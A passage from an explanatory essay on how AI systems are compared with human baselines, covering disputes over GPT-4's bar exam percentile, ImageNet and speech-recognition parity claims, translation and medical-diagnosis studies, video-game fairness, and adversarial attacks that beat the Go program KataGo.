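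Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official grading process, but wrote that they had graded conservatively, that colleagues who read samples had given the same or higher grades, and that anyone could read the answers online. They also argued that GPT-4 would probably have passed even with much lower written scores, so no plausible error would change the main result. Martínez agreed that the grades would have to be wildly wrong to undo a 28-point margin. The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam has therefore held up.

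The two sides disagreed about the percentile. Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither reason supports using February test-takers as the comparison group. The first concerns GPT-4's score, not its rank among test-takers, and the second applies equally to the July 2018 chart, which also predates the pandemic.

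### Newer models on law exams

Later tests have dealt with some of these problems. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) mixed essays by eight models with essays by 42 students on questions from the Thai bar exam, and the graders did not know which were which. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0. The two best models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 20, one point below the best student. However, five of the eight models scored at or below the student median of 11.5, so the models' higher average came from the other three.

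Indian law exams also showed a gap between multiple-choice and written results. According to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average score of past top candidates on all four multiple-choice exams tested. On written papers from another exam, excluding the drafting paper, each of five graders gave Gemini a total 9 to 50 points lower than the human candidate's.

In the spring of 2026, law professors at the University of Maryland graded GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, on the same curve as their students. It got eight grades between B+ and A+. GPT-4 had been below average on such exams in 2023. Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026), in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, called GPT-5.5's results "far short of superhuman" and not clearly better than those of the previous year's model, o3, but warned that the sample was small. Grades that stop at A+ also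 leave little room to show improvement once a model is near the top of the class. AI has clearly moved from the middle of the class to near the top since 2023, at least on exams, which test only part of what lawyers do.

### The 5.1% error rate on ImageNet

Nobody in the bar exam dispute doubted the human scores themselves. But most AI tests have no human scores until researchers recruit people to take them, and those scores depend heavily on whom they recruit.

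ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition programs. A program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, which include 118 breeds of dog. In the annual competition, it could make five guesses per photograph, and its answer counted as correct if any guess matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gave the human error rate as 5.1%. In early 2015, researchers began to claim superhuman accuracy for programs with lower error rates.

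The 5.1% error rate came from just the first of the competition organizers' two expert annotators. Both practiced on a few hundred images before the test. The first then labeled well over a thousand test images. The second labeled 258 and made 31 errors, a rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the program that won in 2014, made 15 errors on the same 258 images. If the organizers had used the second annotator as the human baseline, machines would have counted as superhuman a year earlier.

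Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent about a year getting a better measure of human accuracy. They first corrected the scoring. Nearly a fifth of the images have more than one right answer, as when a photo shows a laptop on a desk. Allowing five guesses can also make some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five. Three of the researchers reviewed every label that 72 programs had proposed for some 40,000 images and marked which were acceptable. Each program or person got a single guess, which counted as correct if it matched any of the acceptable labels.

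Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and then labeled 2,000 different images over 28 days as the test. Half of the test images came from ImageNet and half from a newer collection made in the same way.

| | ImageNet | Newer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Five human labelers | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| Best program of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |

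The best program was more accurate than two of the five people on ImageNet, but less accurate than all five on the newer images. By this measure, the five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the programs of early 2015, so the first superhuman claims were premature if the standard is a well-trained person. The best labeler got more than 99% right on the 590 categories of objects. People made most of their mistakes on animals, particularly dogs.

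These figures also call for caution. All five labelers helped write the study, and three of them had seen the test images while reviewing labels. Those three waited six months before continuing, and the most accurate labeler was one of the two who had not seen the images. A more basic limitation is that the study shows what people can do with training, as Miller's graduate students did for SQuAD. Few people would spend months learning to tell terriers apart. An ordinary adult would do much worse, and may well have been worse at naming dog breeds than the programs of 2015.

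### Two human error rates for the same recordings

In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its software had reached human parity in transcribing telephone conversations. Microsoft measured this by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It used two sets of recordings. Switchboard contains conversations between strangers on a given topic, and CallHome contains calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to follow.

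IBM doubted Microsoft's human baseline and paid for its own (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017).

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human baseline | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's software, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's human baseline | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's software, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

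On both Switchboard and CallHome, IBM's software did better than Microsoft's human baseline but worse than IBM's own human baseline. IBM concluded that human parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Microsoft and IBM gave their human transcribers different tasks. Microsoft sent the recordings through the commercial service it used every week, in which one person transcribes and a second corrects. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) states that the aim was to measure professionals "going about their normal everyday business". These transcribers heard short, separate segments, as the software did. IBM's contractor knew about the experiment and picked transcribers with good records. Three of them worked independently, listening to each recording several times, and a senior colleague checked their work. IBM used the transcriber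 with the fewest errors as its human baseline.

Choosing the best of three transcribers on the test itself makes human performance look better, but it explains little of the gap on CallHome. Before any checking, IBM's weakest transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% there, still well below Microsoft's 11.3%. On Switchboard, the same transcriber's unchecked error rate was 6.1%, slightly worse than Microsoft's figure. A more likely explanation for the CallHome gap is that IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. Microsoft's own researchers suggested this in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017).

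They accepted that IBM had come closer to the limits of human accuracy, but noted that an even larger team, or one whose members could confer, would do better still, and asked "where to draw the line on human effort". They also reported that the differences between Microsoft's software and its transcribers were not statistically significant. The software's 0.1-point lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400. Microsoft's claim holds for the comparison group it named, professionals doing routine commercial work from short clips, but not for careful transcribers who can hear the whole call.

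IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the recordings used to train the software. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. The software had an error rate of 7.5% on them, compared with 5.9% on the familiar speakers. Human transcribers, who had no such training, showed a similar gap, with 7.7% compared with 6.0%. The four speakers were probably just harder to understand, although four is too few to be sure.

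### A review of 115 baselines

These cases are not unusual. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, examined 115 human baselines for large general-purpose models. The researchers used methods for measuring differences between groups of people in psychology, economics and political science to develop recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. They turned these into a checklist and applied it to each baseline. They concluded that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many studies had tested too few people, or had in effect given people and AI systems different tasks.

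ImageNet's single annotator is an example of the first fault. Testing that person on more images would have measured their accuracy more precisely, but would not have shown how much people differ. Even Shankar's five labelers could give only a rough idea of where a program ranks among people, because each labeler is a fifth of the group.

A separate standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. Under a similar rule for the bar exam, OpenAI would have had to describe its comparison group as "people who took the Illinois exam in February 2019", and readers could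 have questioned the choice at once.

### A representative sample of educated adults

Better reporting shows readers which people a developer compared its AI with, but developers can still choose different comparison groups. Two proposals from 2026 would set the group in advance.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), divides mental ability into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing AI systems on several tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private to prevent contamination, and having an independent party check the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Each system would then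 get a percentile for each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match or outperform at least half of the sample in every faculty.

The argument for this group is that it covers a wide range of people who still have the knowledge that real situations require, which people usually develop through schooling and adult life. Requiring this group would also stop developers from picking a weaker one, the kind of choice that made GPT-4's rank so high. Ten separate percentiles would show a weakness that a single average hides.

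Yet the sample leaves out adults who did not finish secondary school, so "better than half of people" would mean better than half of the more educated ones. The number of people this excludes varies greatly between countries. The percentiles would also reveal little about expert work because, as with the birdsong program, a system can rank high among adults in general but be ordinary among specialists. Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and that a company should still test a system on the job it will do. They also report that several of the faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, do not yet have good tests.

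### Scales based on the whole world's population

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI with the whole world's population. They rate a question's difficulty by the share of that population, *p*, that would answer it correctly. The level is *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *B* is a fixed base. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten would answer correctly is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred would answer correctly is at level 2. They use separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.

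Nobody can test a sample of the whole world on every question, so the researchers use language models to estimate the results. They start with published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a British health study. They give a model a question, a description of the people who answered it and the share who got it right, then have it estimate the share of the world population that would get it right, allowing for differences such as age, schooling and language.

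If this worked, it would solve a practical problem that the other proposal does not, by letting researchers place existing tests on a common human scale without recruiting anyone. The scale would also stay the same when a harder test replaced an old one. A level is also more informative than saying that an AI is above or below "the average human".

The evidence that the method works is mixed. Nobody knows the true figures for the world population, so Romero and colleagues checked it on a smaller problem, estimating the results of everyone who took a test from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On a set of reasoning questions, the five language models were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average. This was better than assuming that everyone would do as well as the subgroup, which gave an average error of 6.8 points. On international school tests in mathematics and science,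 the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. The researchers also found larger errors for more culturally distant groups, and estimating results for the whole world would mean extrapolating further than they did in any of their tests.

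They also found that a step up the existing scales means different things for different abilities. The best-fitting base was about 32 for handling large volumes of material, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. A base near 1 means that people did about equally well on questions rated easy and hard, so the comprehension ratings need to change before anyone can use them to compare AI with people.

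Even if the estimates were accurate, specialized knowledge would still be a problem. Few people in the world can apply the American rule against hearsay evidence, mainly because few have studied it, so a question about it would be rated at a high level even if most lawyers found it easy.

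## Time, tools and context: whether both sides took the same test

Microsoft's transcribers worked under the same conditions as its software, while IBM's worked more as a careful transcriber would choose to. Whenever researchers compare people with AI, they must choose whether to hold both sides to the same rules or let each work as it would on the job.

### Identical rules or realistic rules

Identical rules give both sides the same test conditions, as in a controlled experiment. If only one side may use a search engine, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from ability or from the search engine.

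Under realistic rules, each side gets whatever it would have at work. A doctor may look up a drug or phone a colleague, and a program may run several copies of itself at once. This suits someone deciding whether to use an AI, because they want to know how good the finished work will be under normal working conditions.

Suppose a tax adviser and an AI answer 100 client questions, first from memory and then with the tax code open.

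| | From memory | With the tax code |
|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser | 55 | 91 |
| AI | 80 | 86 |

Both sides follow the same rules within each column, but the winner differs between columns, so knowing that the rules were identical isn't very informative without knowing what they were. The scores from memory support the claim that the AI recalls more tax law, but not that it gives better advice, because advisers work with the tax code open.

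Realistic rules also have drawbacks. A person's score then depends on the quality of their workplace as well as their ability, so a result from a teaching hospital may not apply to a village clinic. The rules are also harder to enforce, since a person who can search the web may find the answers to the test. Time limits, such as those at the mathematics olympiad, also complicate the comparison, as does the software developers put around a model, which can change its score on tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

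### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Doctors rarely get all the facts of a case at once, so they ask questions, order tests and think again. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a benchmark around this process and used it to compare physicians with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system they had developed at Microsoft.

The test consists of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them because they are difficult and instructive. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" had revealed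 that the line of inquiry was wrong. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

A second language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's care would be largely the same. The evaluation also adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

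MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the panel's work. The comparison group was 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists.

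| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels at once | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician scored 41%. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This mismatch does not explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

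Some of the rules were the same for both sides. Physicians and AI started with the same summary, questioned the same Gatekeeper, and could order as many tests as they liked. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues reasonably imposed this ban because the cases are online and a search on the symptoms might have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability rather than a chatbot's. But the ban limited the physicians more than the model, which could still draw on the medical literature it had absorbed in training, while the physicians had only what they remembered. The researchers acknowledged that physicians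 normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer difficult cases to specialists. Their result therefore supports only the claim that MAI-DxO solves far more of these cases than a generalist working alone and from memory.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and dealt with the objection about references. Its headline claim, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), was that the system was "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, whereas the preprint had said four times. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the scores behind the change as 83% for MAI-DxO, 22% for physicians without references, and 36% for physicians with textbooks and web searches.

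Using references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. The closed-book rule therefore accounted for only part of the AI's lead.

MAI-DxO's lead also comes less from its panel of simulated doctors than the name suggests. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, as the Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026) noted in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. In the earlier preprint, o3 on its own was already almost as accurate as MAI-DxO with a budget, and the panel mainly cut the cost of tests, by more than two-thirds.

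Critics still objected to the comparison group. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) cautioned that the doctors were not specialists working together, and the technology site TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had asked in 2025 whether the AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. They argued that no single doctor could master such a range of diseases, and that the AI combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth.

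That explains why the AI won, but a hospital would want to know whether the AI beats its existing team. Doctors did eventually solve these cases, since the reference answers come from the journal's accounts of them. The comparison with a lone generalist is more useful for a remote clinic without specialists, a setting the researchers had in mind.

All the patients in the journal's cases were also seriously ill, so the test could not show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease. The *Science* paper added a test on American emergency admissions, where 박 reports 80% for the system and 47% for physicians. The AI's lead was smaller than on the journal's puzzles, but still large. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until results are available, the evidence supports only a claim about solving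 cases on a screen, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has called a step toward "medical superintelligence".

### Translating the news from Chinese

In the diagnosis study, critics objected to what the physicians could use. In machine translation, the dispute was over what the judges could see.

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its software had matched human translators on Chinese news. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowdworkers compared English sentences with the Chinese originals and rated them from 0 to 100. Ratings of the software's translations did not differ significantly from ratings of professional translations that Microsoft had ordered.

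The crowdworkers judged both the human and the machine translations one sentence at a time. This suited the software, which also translated each sentence by itself. But a professional translates an article as a whole, and the crowdworkers couldn't tell from single sentences whether names stayed consistent or whether "it" and "they" referred to the right things.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between Microsoft's machine and human translations without knowing which was which. The translators judged some texts as separate sentences and others as whole documents. They rated adequacy, or how well the English conveyed the Chinese, and fluency, for which they read only the English.

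| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead in adequacy on single sentences was too small to be statistically significant, so Microsoft's finding held up under its own conditions, even with professional judges. When the translators judged whole documents, their preference for the human translations became significant. In one article, for example, the software had given one feature of the Chinese app WeChat several English names, each of which looked acceptable alone. The translators preferred the human versions for fluency in both formats.

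*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reported two more problems. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences came from English articles that people had translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, human translators outperformed the machine. The second problem was the choice of judges. Professional translators agreed with one another more often than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations. Judges who cannot see a difference make the two sides look equal, which favors whichever side is behind.

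Microsoft's software was eventually judged to have matched professional translators at conveying the meaning of isolated news sentences, but not at translating whole news articles. In 2019, the organizers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, changed their test to use only texts that were not themselves translations and to show judges more of each document.

The results still depended on who the judges were. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators, who could see the full document, to mark every error in the best WMT entries of 2020. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, while the competition's crowdworkers had ranked the entries quite differently.

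Large language models, which can translate a whole document at once, have since taken over much of the field. By 2025, ordinary test texts were so easy for the best systems that Kocmi and colleagues, who run the WMT competition, selected difficult ones and subtitled their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, found that published human translations consistently beat those by 2024 models, which were more literal and less varied. The judging method could hide this difference. When students scored the texts by marking errors, they rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine ones. When judges picked the best and worst versions instead, they recognized the human translation as better in 80% to 100% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result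 is now more useful for deciding how to run the comparison than for predicting who would win it.

### Hands and eyes in video games

People seldom question whether physical differences between a human and an AI make a board game unfair. For example, a person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board for it. But in real-time video games, players compete partly on how quickly they can see and act.

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player commands dozens of units on a map much larger than the screen. In January 2019, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches. AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from both players, while a person has to keep moving the view.

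The main complaint about AlphaStar was how it controlled its units. DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional it played. Critics answered that the average was the wrong measure. Professionals make many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar's actions were precise, and in battles it acted in bursts that no human could match.

For a live match that month, DeepMind used a version that had to move its view around the map as a person does, and MaNa beat it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) treats the change as an effort to remove one source of unfairness. The new version had trained for only about a week, so its defeat does not prove that the earlier version won because of its wider view.

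DeepMind then ran a better test, reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). It kept the restricted view and limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar played anonymously against people on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This result is more modest than beating professionals ten games in a row, but it is much harder to attribute to superhuman speed and vision.

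The argument over OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the five-against-five game Dota 2, was partly about whether it played under the same conditions as people. The program received the game's data directly, including the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person would have to click on the units one by one to see them. It could also pick an ability and a target without moving a mouse. An article on the technology site Motherboard called these advantages "basically cheating". OpenAI had given the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory similar to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noted that it still interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people.

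Players also complained that OpenAI had simplified the game. Early matches used a small selection of Dota's characters, and the program could not fight Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat often decides a game. Each player also had an invulnerable courier to deliver items, whereas a team normally shared one that opponents could kill. These changes applied to both sides, but the human players had spent years learning to play under the normal rules.

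OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions before a tournament in August 2018, where its Dota 2 program lost to professionals. In April 2019, a new version beat OG, the world champions, in a live match. Only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters were available, and the program still read the game's data directly. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of competitive games, though one team of people beat it ten times in a row. The OG match showed that the program could beat the best team in the world at a reduced version of Dota 2, but not that it could do so with the full set of characters or from the picture on a screen.

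Haomiao Huang, a writer whom Canaan and colleagues cite, defended AlphaStar's efficiency differently, arguing that DeepMind develops such programs to solve real problems, so it is good that they exploit their strengths. A company that wants software to control a warehouse would not want it slowed to the speed of a human hand. This is a good argument for realistic rules when the claim is that a program is useful, but it does not support a claim that the program has better strategy than a professional, because a player with faster hands can win with a worse plan.

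### Whether any comparison can be fair

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest between a person and an AI is impossible. They list seven possible sources of unfairness: what each side can perceive, what actions it can take, how much it has practiced, what knowledge others have compiled for it, how much computing power it has, whether emotions and fatigue affect it, and how much it knows about the world outside the game. Knowledge of the outside world usually favors people. Someone who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid.

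The researchers argue that attempts to even things out have no natural stopping point. Deep Blue used stored tables of opening moves and searched through future positions, so perhaps Kasparov should have had the same tables and spare boards to try out moves. If people may keep adding tools, they eventually have a copy of the program and just play its moves. If organizers instead keep removing the machine's advantages, they eventually have to forbid calculation itself, and no machine could win. Making the program play from the screen doesn't solve the problem, because a camera has no blind spot and a program can measure distances more exactly than an eye can. The researchers conclude that only a system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human" could compete on fully equal terms.

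This objection is convincing against inferring human-level intelligence from a victory in one game, but most claims are narrower and require much less than complete fairness. Contests between people are not completely fair either, since one chess player may have had better teachers or steadier nerves than another, and spectators count both as part of skill.

A narrow claim can be judged by asking whether a particular difference in conditions could have produced the result. Researchers can often find out by changing that condition and running the test again. When Microsoft gave physicians their reference books, MAI-DxO still outperformed them by a wide margin, so the closed-book rule cannot account for the result. When Läubli's team showed translators whole documents, the preference reversed, so the sentence-by-sentence format had been hiding the humans' advantage. Neither test was fair in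 all seven respects, but a narrow claim doesn't require that.

Some conditions can't be made equal, since a program has no childhood and doesn't get nervous. For these, organizers need a looser standard, and Canaan and colleagues discuss one that Peter Stone and other researchers proposed for soccer matches between robots and people. The rules should preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at soccer. Under that standard, a robot must not run much faster than a person can, but it doesn't need to get tired. People will disagree about what is essential, as StarCraft players, who admire fast hands in one another, did with DeepMind. But they can settle this before a match by writing down the rules, as DeepMind did when it limited AlphaStar's actions.

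## Average strength and hidden weaknesses: the case of Go

The fairness disputes over video games were mostly about speed and vision, which hardly matter in Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. That version had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the 2016 version 100–0. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and the version that beat Lee a rating of 3,739. With a gap of 1,446 points, the higher-rated player should win more than 99.9% of games.

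Other groups then built programs on the same principle. One of these programs, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the top 30 professionals. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, overtook ELF OpenGo early in its training and kept improving.

Lee's one win was an early sign of a weakness in AlphaGo. In the fourth game, he played an unexpected move in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program's estimate of its chances of winning didn't fall until about eight moves later.

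### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary began with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. It planned ahead by using KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

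The first adversary won by exploiting how the game was scored. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, stones that human players would agree are lost still count until someone captures them. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed before capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead.

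Go players could fairly dismiss this as a scoring technicality. The researchers therefore stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

### The ring of stones

Suppose KataGo, playing White, has surrounded a small black group with a closed ring of stones, and more black stones surround the ring. Black can still capture the ring by filling the empty points beside it. A human player would see those points running out and save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

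KataGo normally looks ahead before it moves, and each "visit" is one step in that search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

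The adversary is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat. Elo ratings cannot represent these results. Because the adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time, it should be rated about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it should be rated higher still. Yet KataGo easily beats amateurs in normal play.

Timbers and colleagues found weaknesses like KataGo's in a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later self-taught program. Using a similar method, they won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

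### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost anyone almost every time. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and a similar program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

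The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People adapted the idea more successfully, and other players have since used it against both of these programs as well as FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgment that a person can understand and exploit without relying on one memorized sequence of moves.

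### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with a ring under attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was to use later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this practice. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that the patch-based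 design might be the cause, because a program that judges safety locally could misjudge a large ring. The researchers trained a new attacker against each finished defense.

| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
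| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these attackers captured rings, whose shapes differed in ways that seem slight to people. People find each version about as easy to defend against as the others, but a program that had learned to handle one shape often failed on the next. The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

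The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separate attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a KataGo trained on enough different attacks might become fully resistant. The obstacle is computing power, because finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much of it as learning to resist them.

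The transformer's defeat makes the type of network an unlikely cause and leaves self-play as the main suspected cause. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that recognizes when a ring is in danger, so it may never discover its mistake. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the researchers do not rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, repeats the original KataGo result and describes MADRID, a faster way to find situations that a program handles badly, which does not require training an opponent. If such methods work in Go, they could make it easier for both attackers and defenders to find attacks.

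### What "superhuman" can mean here

One claim is that KataGo beats every human who is not using a known trick against it. The evidence for this is very strong, and Wang and colleagues accept the claim. They chose KataGo because it was so far above human level that they expected it to be hard to beat.

A stronger claim is that KataGo has no weakness a human could exploit. Pelrine's games refuted this for the 2022 versions, and Tseng and colleagues refuted it for several of the defended versions by finding attacks that a human could play.

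It is harder to judge whether KataGo understands Go as people do, because "understands" has no agreed test. It clearly does not understand the safety of rings as people do. A novice can learn the danger from a short explanation, while KataGo practiced on a great many examples and still failed when the shape changed. But a Go player needs many other concepts, and professionals use KataGo to analyze their own games, which would make little sense if its judgment were generally poor.

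### Whether a superhuman player can lose to an amateur

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong drew a blunt conclusion in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The simplest argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. A superhuman player is better than every human player.
2. The better of two players wins most of their games.
3. An amateur won most of their games against KataGo.

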